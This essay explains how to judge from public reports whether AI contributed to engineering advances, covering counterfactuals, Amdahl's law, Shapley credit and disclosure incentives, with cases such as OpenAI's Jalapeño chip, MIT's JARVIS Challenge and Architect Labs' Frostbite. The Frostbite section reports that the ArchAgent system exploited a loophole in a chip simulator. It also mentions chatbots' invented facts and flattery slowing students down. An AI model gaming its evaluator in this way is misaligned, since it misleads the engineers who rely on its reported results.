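# How to tell from public reports whether AI contributed to a technological advance

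## What it means to say that AI contributed to an advance

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use it to develop engines, chips, drugs and much else, alongside other sources of progress: better materials, experienced staff, and brute-force engineering, which means making progress by paying for more tests, prototypes, computing power or people. Announcements mostly describe the resulting device. ASDNews' *GE Aerospace Completes Latest Test Milestone* (2025), for example, covers early durability tests for a future jet engine, dust tests still to come, and a total of more than 250 tests in the wider programme. All of that could be true whether AI contributed a great deal to the project or nothing at all.

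Deciding whether AI contributed to an advance is a problem of attribution, which means working out how much of a result is due to one of its several causes. If "contributed" is left vague, an outsider can easily credit AI with an improvement that came from a new alloy or a larger budget, or miss a real contribution because nobody mentioned it.

### Where machine learning enters a project

An engineering project runs roughly from an idea through design, simulation, building and testing to manufacture, often returning to earlier stages. Machine-learning tools exist for every stage, but research on them is uneven. *Data-Driven Methods and AI in Engineering Design* (Afifi, Wittig et al., 2025) reviewed 114 papers from 2014 to mid-2024 on machine learning and statistical methods in mechanical product development. Of these, 52 dealt with the overall design of a system, 30 with detailed design and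 simulation, 26 with putting the parts together, and 20 with validation, which checks that the finished product does its job in real use (a few papers count twice). Classical statistics still dominated in validation. These publication counts don't measure use inside companies, and they stop before the current generation of AI agents.

At the idea stage, language models summarise literature and lay out options. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, see more promise in the next step, generating candidate designs, where there are too many possibilities for a person to search and plenty of data to learn from. Engineers already had software for that search. A genetic algorithm, for example, proposes shapes, scores them with a simulation, and builds the next round from the best ones. *EngiBench* (2025) describes two machine-learning alternatives. A surrogate model learns to predict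 the score, so the search needs fewer simulations, while an inverse-design model generates shapes directly.

Machine learning is easiest to confuse with ordinary software in simulation. Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025) explain in *Fluid Intelligence* how a conventional program computes the flow of air around a car or a wing. It divides the space into cells, sometimes billions of them, and sets up equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in each one. Then it starts from a poor guess and corrects it repeatedly until the equations nearly balance in every cell. This method doesn't learn from earlier cases, whereas a surrogate is a machine-learning model trained on the stored results of past simulations. It gives an answer in under a second on a modest graphics processor. The best surrogates come near the accuracy of conventional solvers for particular uses, but Ashton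 and colleagues say that how well they carry over to new uses is still a key question.

In race-car design, one detailed flow calculation can take tens of thousands of processor-core hours. *Faster by Design* (2026) reports a learned model that approximates these calculations accurately enough for early design work, using simulation data that specialists at the car maker Dallara produced and checked. Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations*, warns that predictions good enough for preliminary exploration may still be too unreliable for certification or for the databases of aerodynamic loads that aircraft designers need. One remedy is to use a neural network's prediction as the starting guess for a conventional solver, which then corrects it. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) reports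 that this cut the median solver time by a factor of 5.8 over 200 matched runs. An engineer who used such a program could truthfully report having run a flow simulation without mentioning the neural network.

Later in development, AI tools are also used to make and test hardware. *Researchers develop explainable AI that can reason, decide and act*, from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, describes a system that controls a manufacturing process and can also turn a plain-language description of an object into instructions for making it. One paper that Afifi and colleagues reviewed uses statistical learning to decide which tests of an embedded system to run first. Chip designers can do much of their testing before any chip exists. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that OpenAI's head of hardware described running hundreds of AI agents overnight to check a design, fix its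 signal timing and shrink its area.

The label "AI" is a poor guide to whether AI contributed to an advance. The useful test is whether the software learned its behaviour from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, place machine learning that merely speeds up a traditional physics simulation outside the legal definition of an AI system. A firm could therefore run a learned flow model every day and truthfully say that it used no AI system in that legal sense. Reports can also apply the label to software that did not learn from data. The University of Sheffield announced the test of a "world-first" AI-designed rocket engine, designed by LEAP 71's program Noyron. Yet the company's co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media (2026) that Noyron is deterministic, consists of algorithms, physics,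 logic and rules, and does not work like ChatGPT. On that description, Noyron is not a machine-learning tool, although Kayser also said that it allowed the company to test a completely new engine every four weeks. The Commission does count expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, among AI techniques, so Noyron arguably has a better claim to the regulator's label than a neural network inside a flow solver.

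### The counterfactual contribution

A project's use of such a tool does not show what difference the tool made. The counterfactual contribution of an AI tool is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Without a surrogate, for example, engineers would run the conventional solver, perhaps on fewer designs, or rely on experience, so the surrogate should be compared with whichever of these is the next-best option.

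The difference can be measured in months, money, performance or chance of success, and these do not convert neatly into one another. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates the success rate of drugs that enter clinical trials, about ten percent, from the time a trial takes once it has begun. Suppose an AI tool raised the success rate to twenty percent. A company would then need an average of five candidates for each success instead of ten, but each trial would take as long as before, so the timeline of a single drug would not show the improvement.

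Reports about AI conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the engineers used AI, that AI helped, and that the advance would not have come without AI. "The engineers used AI" describes how people worked, and a single chatbot query is enough to make it true. "AI helped" means that the work went better, by some measure, than it would have without AI. The effect can be negative if people lose more time to a tool's mistakes than they save by using it. "The advance would not have come without AI" means that no other approach would have produced it. This claim is not very informative without a date, because most engineering results would eventually be reached some other way.

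OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, shows all three. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It credited the speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, to the chip company Broadcom's expertise, and to OpenAI models that accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". So the engineers used AI, and the company thinks that it helped. In an earlier podcast from OpenAI (2025), Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that the models had found large reductions in chip area, but probably none that human designers could not have found. He said the experts typically already had the idea on a list, behind about twenty others, and would have needed another month to reach it.

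That is an unusually clear counterfactual from a source with a strong incentive to advertise its models, and it contradicts the claim that the optimisations were impossible without AI. It also shows that time saved by AI can be used to improve a design. The team let the models keep optimising until its deadline, so at least some of the saved month went into making the chip smaller rather than finishing it earlier.

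### Why a very fast tool may barely move the finish date

Saving time on one stage shortens a project only in proportion to that stage's share of the whole. Let *s* be the share of total time that the stage takes, and *k* the factor by which the tool speeds it up. The rest of the project still takes 1 − *s* of the original time, and the accelerated stage now takes *s*/*k*. Hence:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

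If a project takes 60 months, 18 of them spent on design, and design becomes three times faster (*s* = 0.3, *k* = 3), design takes 6 months. The other stages still take 42 months, so the project takes 48, an overall speed-up of 1.25. Even if design took no time, the project would take 42 months, a speed-up of 1.43. The unaccelerated stages are the bottleneck, meaning that they limit the overall pace however fast the rest becomes.

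The table shows how many months the same 60-month project would take with other values. The factor of 17.3 is a measured value, reported in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* for the time needed to optimise an aerodynamic shape for speeds near the speed of sound.

| Time originally spent on the stage | Stage 3 times faster | Stage 17.3 times faster | Stage takes no time |
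|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (10%) | 56 | 54.3 | 54 |
| 18 months (30%) | 48 | 43.0 | 42 |
| 36 months (60%) | 36 | 26.1 | 24 |

Moving down a column changes the result far more than moving along a row. Afifi and colleagues cite a model of sound radiation that ran 1,500 times faster than the standard method. For a six-month stage, raising the factor from 17.3 to 1,500 would save only about ten more days. The figures in press releases are nearly always values of *k*. GE Aerospace (2026) announced a generative AI app that takes seconds to produce hundreds of preliminary designs for a hypersonic ramjet, a jet engine for speeds above five times that of sound. The work typically takes months. If those early studies took three months of a five-year programme, the app could shorten the programme to 57 months at best. GE Aerospace did not say what share of the programme the studies take up, so readers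 can't work out how much sooner it would finish.

The formula is a simplification that can overestimate or underestimate the time saved. It assumes that the stages follow one another. If design runs in parallel with a slower job, such as qualifying a new material, speeding up design saves no time overall. The formula also assumes that the other stages stay the same length, but a better simulation might spare the team a failed prototype, and a bad simulation might lead the team to build an extra one. Engineers may also use the time they save to consider more designs, which improves the device but doesn't finish it sooner.

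Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research with the same kind of average but lets the laboratory shift a fixed budget between tasks. Suppose a third of spending goes on machines and these become infinitely productive. The plain formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which multiplies the speed-up by another 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, with the rest belonging to equipment such as microscopes and furnaces, the speed-up falls to 1.44. It is much larger if AI also takes over people's work. If infinitely good AI does all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human tasks, research goes four times faster; with nine tenths of the human tasks, it goes 225 times faster. So a case for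 a dramatic effect has to rest mainly on how many of the tasks AI can do.

Agrawal and colleagues write research productivity as a product of four factors, for questions, ideas, designs and testing, so doubling any one factor doubles the whole. This is compatible with the time saved at one step being capped by the rest, because durations add up whereas chances of success multiply. A tool that doubles the chance of success at one step therefore doubles the expected number of successes, even if every step takes as long as before. This gain is also capped, since a ten percent chance can improve at most tenfold. For drugs in particular, an AI effect could be large without changing any project's schedule.

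### The JARVIS Challenge

In 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried out AI assistants on a complete piece of hardware. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes the JARVIS Challenge, which gave 31 undergraduates in seven teams four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. The target was 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and five runs of 60 seconds. Many of the students had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. The teams had practically unlimited use of the leading language models, along with machine shops, outside manufacturers, commercial design software, and weekly progress reviews from professors.

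The models were useful for summarising textbooks, learning design software, finding suppliers and comparing design options. From the second week, when detailed drawings and parts were due, the models' invented facts, flattery and weak grasp of physics slowed the students down. The suppliers found through AI searches had no interest in the students' tight schedule, and the ones that delivered had personal relationships with team members. One team withdrew in the first week, and two had completed full engine tests by the end of May. According to a caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), the four weeks were for designing the engine and for building and testing a small-scale combustor, so "a jet engine in four weeks" overstates what happened.

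Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially accelerate the engineering of safety-critical hardware, and that manufacturing "remained the fundamental rate-limiting step". The two statements are compatible because, in terms of the formula, *k* was large for analysis and design while much of the time went to other work. The evidence for the second is stronger, since anyone present could watch teams wait for parts. Showing that AI made the work faster requires knowing how long it would have taken without AI, and MIT AeroAstro describes no comparison group of similarly experienced teams with the same workshops and professors but no language models. Economists often look for such a group after the fact, with methods like difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who got a tool with the change among similar people who did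 not.

Comparing the teams does not show whether AI helped. The winners, 811 Crew, whose engine started and produced net thrust, had resisted using AI throughout. Fast and Fractured, which had no previous gas turbine experience, had used it heavily. It was the only finalist whose small combustor lit at the first attempt, but its full engine seized when the rotor rubbed against the housing. Experience is a confounder here, another cause that varied along with AI use and could explain the same outcome. 811 Crew included people who had taken courses on gas turbine design, and the professor Zachary Cordero noted that performance correlated strongly with year in school. Another professor, Andreea Bobu, thought that scepticism about AI had made the winners slower, which would mean that AI could have helped even them. She may well be right, but this is an expert's estimate of what would have happened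 with AI, which the competition did not measure.

### Dividing the credit

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without AI, we might still have no sensible way to say what percentage of an advance is due to AI. Suppose a turbine uses 6% less fuel because it combines a new alloy with cooling channels that an AI tool designed. The alloy survives the turbine's higher operating temperature only with those channels, and the channels help only at that temperature. Without the AI tool the saving is zero, so the tool's counterfactual contribution is the whole 6%. Without the alloy the saving is also zero, so the alloy's contribution is 6% as well. The contributions add up to 12%, twice the actual saving, because each one measures what would be lost if only that input were missing, and the alloy and the tool are complementary inputs, each worth little without the other.

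The usual way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. An input's share is the improvement it brings when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. If the alloy is added first, it contributes nothing and the AI tool then contributes 6 percentage points; in the other order, the amounts are reversed. Each input's share is therefore 3 points, half of the gain. The split is uneven if, for example, the alloy alone saves 3%, the AI channels alone save 1%, and both together save 6%. The AI tool then adds 1 point when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its share is 2 points and the alloy's is 4.

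This is a fair rule for dividing praise or royalties, but the shares are easy to misread as measures of how much the advance depended on AI. When both inputs are necessary, AI gets half the credit, although none of the saving would survive without it. The share also depends on how finely the causes are listed. If the special furnace that the alloy requires is counted as a third necessary input, AI's share drops from a half to a third, although nothing about the turbine has changed. When inputs can replace each other, the share overstates how much the advance depended on AI. If an ordinary optimisation program would have found the same channels just as quickly, removing the AI tool would lose nothing, but a Shapley split between the two programs still gives it half the credit. Brockman's account of the chip optimisations is close to this case, because experts would have reached them a month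 later.

The calculation also requires the performance of versions that nobody built, such as the turbine with the new alloy and old channels. Researchers can estimate this when they have many systems to compare. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a statistical model to image-recognition systems and used Shapley values to divide their improvement between better algorithms, more computing power and more data. It attributed roughly 30% to 55% of the improvement to computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for language models. Both papers used Shapley values because the coefficients of a nonlinear model don't directly give each factor's percentage share.

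How much one input contributes can depend on how much of another is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots) and a better balance between model size and training data. The gain from both depends on scale, so much of the progress that earlier estimates credited to algorithms may not have appeared without the growth in computing power. An AI design tool's contribution may likewise depend on how many of its proposals a company can afford to build and test, in which case its share of the credit at one firm is no guide to its share at another.

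## What announcements leave out and what news coverage adds

The engineers behind a technical result know which tools they used and how much work people still had to do. Their company usually turns some of this into an announcement, and journalists turn the announcement into a story. Both the company and the journalists may understate or exaggerate AI's role, because everyone involved has reasons to mention it or leave it out that have little to do with how much it helped.

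The start-up Quilter makes AI software that lays out circuit boards by placing the components and routing the connections between them. For a demonstration called Project Speedrun, Quilter produced a working Linux computer with 843 components on two boards. Electronics Lab reported that one engineer spent 38.5 hours (about a week of full-time work) cleaning up the software's layouts, compared with an estimated 428 hours for doing the whole job by hand. The elevenfold saving therefore depends on that estimate. Tech Edition, in *AI designs a Linux computer with 843 parts in a single week*, described the computer as "designed almost entirely by artificial intelligence" and said it took a single week from conception to assembly. Readers can't tell from that description how much of the work the engineer did. The description also counts deciding what to build as part of the week, whereas the elevenfold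 figure covers only the layout.

### Why developers keep quiet about AI

Undisclosed use is the use of AI in a project whose public reports do not mention it. The simplest reason is trade secrecy. Customers need to know an engine's thrust, but naming the learned model that helped shape its turbine blades would mainly help competitors, who could buy the same tool or start collecting similar training data. It is hard to estimate how common undisclosed use is, because firms that fully conceal it leave no evidence for researchers to count.

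Other firms have nothing to hide but don't consider their use of AI news. Akopyan (2026) wrote in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, an article for the patent-law site IPWatchdog, that "using AI is routine now". Companies don't announce that their engineers used spreadsheets, and a neural network inside a flow solver may soon be just as unremarkable. Some firms may not regard such a network as AI, and the European Commission's guidelines would support that view. If this is right, disclosure could fall as use rises, because a tool is most newsworthy when few people have it.

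Concern for professional credit can also keep people from mentioning AI. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, which found that people rated colleagues who used AI as less competent and less motivated, and that AI users expected to be judged this way. An engineer who wants a promotion for designing a cooling channel has little reason to volunteer that a program suggested it.

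Patent law adds a formal reason to describe inventions as human work. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's current rules, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 28, 2025), only a human being who conceived the invention can be an inventor. Conception requires "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or a research plan is not enough. The office treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. Examiners should reject all claims in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. Otherwise the office generally presumes that the people named are the true inventors. When a foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the American version must list only the person.

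The list of inventors on an American patent doesn't show whether AI contributed. It looks the same whether an engineer drew a part by hand or settled on the solution after an AI system proposed a hundred candidates. This is unlikely to change soon, because the rule on inventorship comes from the courts. Rich and Borella (2025) note that the new guidance and the February 2024 version it replaced both interpret the same court decisions. They compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but the referees watch for different things.

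Lawyers' advice probably makes patent files even less informative. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends that companies document the human contribution and avoid naming AI systems in application materials. Read literally, this advice goes further than the patent office's rule, which forbids applicants to list AI as an inventor but lets them mention it as a tool. Applicants must tell the office about information that bears on whether their invention deserves a patent. That can include information that comes to light in an exchange with an AI system, but using AI does not trigger the duty by itself, as Akopyan (2026) explains in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*.

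Financial incentives can have the same effect. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that uncertainty over who or what contributed to an AI-assisted invention is a distinct risk, and that buyers should price it in. If they do, a patent owner gains by keeping detailed records of the human contribution and loses by boasting about the AI's. Those records might be entirely accurate and still include very little about AI, because their purpose is to prove that a person conceived the invention.

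### Why companies overstate AI's part, and why journalists go along

A company that sells AI, or hopes to raise money as an AI company, has the opposite incentive, to overstate what its AI does. American authorities have pursued several firms over such claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000 in penalties. Delphia had said that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants, which needed human help with the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud.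 They alleged that he raised over $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, while contractors in the Philippines did much of the work by hand.

All these cases concern what a product or service did once customers were using it. An investigator can count how many drive-through orders needed a human. A claim that AI designed a chip is much harder to check, because the evidence is in the developer's own logs and the chip works equally well whoever designed it. A lack of prosecutions over design claims would therefore be weak evidence that those claims are true.

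Exaggeration often starts in the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. About a third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81% also exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 18% of the stories based on other releases. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since an exciting finding might tempt both press officers and journalists to overstate it. The percentages also come from health research, so they may not hold for engines or chips. A reader who suspects an inflated story should first compare the press release with the technical paper or report, if there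 is one.

Editors have an incentive to put AI in a headline because "AI made it in 3 weeks" attracts more readers than a description of a cooling system. Fast Company Middle East's *It took NASA decades to develop this special rocket engine* used that phrase about an engine designed by LEAP 71's program Noyron. The article called Noyron an AI engineer that had "designed, manufactured, and tested" the engine, although its makers describe a deterministic program built on rules and physics. Even if Noyron were a machine-learning tool, the headline's comparison would be little evidence of the software's ability, because NASA spent its decades working out how such engines behave and LEAP 71 could start from the published results.

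### Raptor 3: an AI contribution that nobody announced

SpaceX's statements about the Raptor 3, the engine for the third version of its Starship rocket, are about hardware. Tesla Oracle's *Raptor 3 Starship engine is lighter, less complicated yet more powerful* (2024) quotes the company's announcement that the engine can fly again quickly, needs no heat shield, performs better and is easier to make. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, explained the engineering in a post quoted in The Space Bucket's *SpaceX’s Starship Raptor 3 Engine Is About To Start Testing*. SpaceX built the secondary flow paths into the engine itself, along with regenerative cooling, which protects hot parts by running propellant through channels inside them. As a result, the engine no longer needed a heat shield. Without the shield, any leaking gas escapes straight into the superheated plasma around the engines, so the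 rocket could also do without more than ten tons of fire suppression.

The weights fit this explanation. Reim and Norris report in *The Algorithm*, an article on SpaceX's engineering method, that the engine alone lost 232 pounds, going from 3,594 in the previous version to 3,362. Counting the equipment that the rocket carries for each engine, the weight fell by 2,546 pounds, from 6,338 to 3,792. So about nine tenths of the saving came from equipment around the engine that SpaceX could leave out. Musk called the amount of work behind the simplification "staggering" and did not credit it to AI.

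In January 2026 an automated news site added claims about AI to its coverage of the same engine. Blockchain.News' *SpaceX Unveils Raptor 3* (2026) was based on a social media post by Sawyer Merritt, a commentator on the electric-car industry, that gave figures for thrust, cost and weight. The site added that AI tools "likely contributed to its weight reduction of 2,425 pounds per engine", but it stated AI's role with more confidence elsewhere in the article. The opening sentence said the engine's development "heavily relies" on advances in AI, and the closing questions and answers said AI "plays a crucial role". A version from three weeks earlier, Blockchain.News' *SpaceX Unveils Raptor 3* (2025), was similar. It said the engine's development "likely benefited from AI tools", but it opened by calling the advance "heavily influenced" by trends in AI, and its closing answers presented AI's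 help with design and simulation as a fact.

The supporting argument is that aerospace companies, including SpaceX, use AI in simulations. That may be true, but it would be equally true if the engine had gained weight. It doesn't show that AI helped, let alone how many pounds it saved. Most of the weight removed was heat shields and related equipment, which a learned model may or may not have helped eliminate. The January article is also unreliable on simpler matters. It puts the thrust at about 330 metric tons, whereas Reim and Norris give 280 tons and Kuper, in *SpaceX lifts curtain on latest version of Starship launch vehicle*, reports a later figure of 250 tonnes.

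*SpaceX simplifies Raptor engine*, in the 3D-printing magazine TCT, suggested that 3D printing could have made the same engine's merged parts possible, while noting that SpaceX had given no specifics. This guess, however, found some support. When an early SpaceX investor credited 3D printing, Musk replied "Indeed" and praised the company's metal printers. Writers who specialise in a technology tend to see it everywhere, so readers should check whether someone with inside knowledge has confirmed the guess.

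None of this rules out an AI contribution to Raptor 3. SpaceX could use learned flow models every day and consider them too routine or too valuable to discuss. It unveiled the engine in 2024. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that it acquired the AI company xAI on February 2, 2026. Now that SpaceX has an AI business to promote, we have more reason to expect it to mention AI if AI is important in a later engine. For Raptor 3, we can conclude only that SpaceX attributed the weight saving to simplification and that AI's part in it is unknown.

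### Redwood and Frostbite: AI in the headline

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, develops AI systems that design chips, so it has a commercial interest in crediting AI. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, a chip design for running AI models in robots and drones, as the "World's First Fully AI-Designed AI Chip That Runs AI Models". Below that headline, the company explained that two human architects wrote the specification, and that the AI system used it to produce the circuit description, tests, firmware and drivers in under two weeks. The human-written specification is a substantial exception to "fully". In a later post, the company described Redwood as a case in which its AI systems had worked from a given architecture.

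The subheading also omits a qualification when it states that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a family of small computers for robots. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The reported 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt compares measurements of a real Jetson with a projection of how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it. The projection is based on measurements from the FPGA, which makes it better than simulation alone, but a manufactured chip could still perform differently.

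In this case the trade press was more careful than the company. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, called the project "a prototype and a projection", but still a useful look at how chip design could change. R&D World attributed the design claims to the press release. It also reported that Nvidia had announced a new Jetson module that same week, due in the first half of 2027, with twice the performance of the current one. Redwood may therefore face stronger competition by the time anyone manufactures it.

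Architect Labs made a bolder claim three months later in *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), published on November 18. It presents a general-purpose processor "discovered, designed, and verified end-to-end by AI", with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core. This time the company says the AI started without an architecture. Its agents read research papers, compared ideas in simple software models and settled on interaction nets, a way of computing that dates from 1990. An interaction net represents a program as a network of nodes and runs it by repeatedly rewriting connected pairs. Pairs that are ready for rewriting never overlap, so the chip can process many at once. A conventional processor needs extra circuitry to find out which instructions depend on each other.

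People still made several decisions that shaped the result. They chose the 25 test programs that defined what the chip should be good at, from matrix multiplication to sorting. They let the agents use 10 of these for tuning and kept 15 for the final test, five of which they added later. Three of the programs follow a standard benchmark but are 64 times smaller, because the full versions were impractical for exploratory work. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), the team also deleted the agents' first specification, a 141-page document, when the first circuit design showed that many of the specification's numbers were physically impossible.

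Keeping 15 programs back was good practice, and it makes the headline figure of 4.59 easier to interpret. TechSpot reports that Frostbite's advantage was 6.02-fold on the ten programs the agents had tuned for and 3.83-fold on the 15 they had not seen, with a geometric mean of 4.59 across all 25 programs. Someone who wants to run a new program should expect something closer to 3.83, which is 17% below the headline and 36% below the tuned result. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with tuning, since the two sets contain different kinds of program. Three of the ten tuned programs consist of many independent pieces of work, which suits interaction nets, compared with three of the 15 unseen ones. A 3.83-fold advantage on unseen programs would still be very large if it held after manufacture.

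How impressive the result is also depends on the core it was compared with. Architect Labs calls that core a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". Superscalar means the core can start more than one instruction at a time, and many readers will picture a laptop's main processor. TechSpot describes a simple in-order core, which starts instructions in the order the program lists them, much like the small cores phones use for light background tasks. Both descriptions can be true of the same core. The company declined to name it for legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, put "in-order core" and "pre-silicon tests" in the headline and gave the 3.83 figure in the summary below it.

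"Pre-silicon" means that nobody has manufactured the chip, so all the power figures come from models. This matters more when AI agents design the chip, because they try huge numbers of changes and keep whatever scores well. If the model of the chip mistakenly rewards a bad design, a persistent search may find it. ArchAgent, an AI system for computer architecture, found and exploited a loophole in a popular chip simulator, according to a paper abstract carried by Science to Startup. This happened, according to the paper, because the simulator dates from a time when its only users were people acting in good faith. Architect Labs' agents also tested their changes against a fast software model of the chip. There is no evidence that they exploited a flaw in it, but a manufactured chip would be a much stronger test.

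Even a perfect measurement of Frostbite would not show how much AI contributed, because the 3.83 figure comes from comparing a new kind of processor with a conventional one. Measuring the AI system's contribution would require comparing Frostbite with the interaction-net processor that human engineers could have built with the same time and money. That processor might have been nearly as efficient, in which case most of the advantage comes from an idea from 1990, and AI's contribution was to choose it and develop it quickly. Or human engineers might never have tried the idea, since a processor that cannot run existing software is an unattractive investment.

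To get an American patent on Frostbite, Architect Labs would have to name a person who conceived the invention. The company has written that some of the features its AI systems came up with surprised it. That statement appeals to investors, but it could hurt the company in a dispute over whether a human had a settled idea of those features.

### Where researchers report their own AI use

Mathematicians are much more forthcoming. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November 2026, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). One likely reason is that the paper is itself the product, so mathematicians announce their own work rather than going through a press office. Other mathematicians are also interested in AI's part in a proof, whereas an airline does not much care how an engine's designers chose the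 shape of a blade.

The figure is probably closer to a minimum than an exact measure of AI use. Few authors would invent help from AI, but some who had it will not have disclosed it. If no one claimed it falsely and 80% of those who had help disclosed it, a reported share of 50% would mean a true share of 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI mattered, since "contribution" could cover anything from a tidier lemma to the whole proof.

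Elsewhere in science, disclosure can be rare even where journals ask for it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI. Actual use was far higher. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, based on words that suddenly became more common after chatbots appeared. If that rate applied to He and Bu's papers, fewer than one user in a hundred disclosed it. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, and help with wording matters less than help with a discovery. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people will mention AI just because a rule tells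 them to.

### What a count of reports can tell us

It is tempting to measure AI's influence by counting how many reported advances mention it. The trouble is that such a count mixes actual use with the habits of the people writing the reports. Let *u* be the share of advances that used AI, *d* the share of those whose reports say so, and *f* the share of the remaining advances that reports wrongly credit to AI. The share of all advances that reports credit to AI is then:

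*r* = *u*·*d* + (1 − *u*)·*f*

The first term counts correct reports and the second counts false ones. Suppose that half of all advances used AI, that reports mention it in 30% of those cases, and that they wrongly credit AI in 10% of the others. Then *r* = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, so reports show 20% where the truth is 50%. Out of 100 advances:

| | Reports credit AI | Reports don't credit AI | Total |
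|---|---|---|---|
| AI used | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| AI not used | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Reporters invent AI contributions fairly often, but reports leave out real ones more often, so the total is too low. In this example, 5 of the 20 credited advances did not use AI and 35 of the 80 uncredited ones did, so someone who believed every report would be wrong about 40 of the 100 advances. Correcting only the false credits would lower the total from 20% to 15%, further from the true figure of 50%.

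Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

*u* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

This requires both *d* and *f*, and a count of reports supplies neither. The same 20% is compatible with very different realities:

| Share of AI use that reports mention (*d*) | Share of other advances wrongly credited (*f*) | True share that used AI (*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% |
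| 30% | 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | anything from 0% to 100% |

In the last row, reports credit AI equally often whether or not anyone used it, so they contain no information about use. If *d* and *f* are unknown, *u* could be anything from 0 to 100%. The observed count could arise if nobody used AI and *f* were 20%, or if everybody used it and *d* were 20%. Collecting more reports would make the estimate of *r* more precise but would not narrow the range for *u*.

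Partial knowledge narrows the range. If an audit showed that reports wrongly credit AI in at most 10% of cases, then at least 11% of the advances must have used it, even if every user had disclosed it. It would be better to take a random sample of advances, get confidential access to the engineers and their records, and compare what happened with what the public reports said. Researchers could then estimate *d* and *f* and apply the estimates to a larger set of reports from the same industry and period, though estimates from mathematics would not work for rocket engines, and those from 2024 might not work for 2026.

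Changes in reporting habits can also create a false trend or hide a real one. In the same example, if AI becomes fashionable and companies mention it in 70% of the cases where they used it, up from 30%, the share of reports crediting AI doubles to 40% with no change in use. If AI instead spreads to 90% of advances and becomes so ordinary that companies mention it only 15% of the time when they use it, the share of reports crediting AI falls from 20% to 14.5% even though its use nearly doubles.

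## Long development histories and the dating of AI's part

The engineering behind an announcement may be many years older than the AI tools readers have in mind. For example, SpaceX unveiled the Raptor 3 before it acquired xAI, so the acquisition cannot explain the engine's original design. Readers can check dates without confidential records, and doing so can rule out some claims about AI.

### The dating test

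To apply the test, an outsider needs to know when the engineers started using the AI tool, when the main design stopped changing (the design freeze), and when the company announced the result. The order of these dates limits what the tool could have done:

| When the engineers started using the tool | What it could have affected |
|---|---|
| Before the design freeze | The main design and everything after it |
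| Between the freeze and the announcement | Later stages only, such as testing, manufacture, certification and forecasts of performance |
| After the announcement | Nothing in the announced result |

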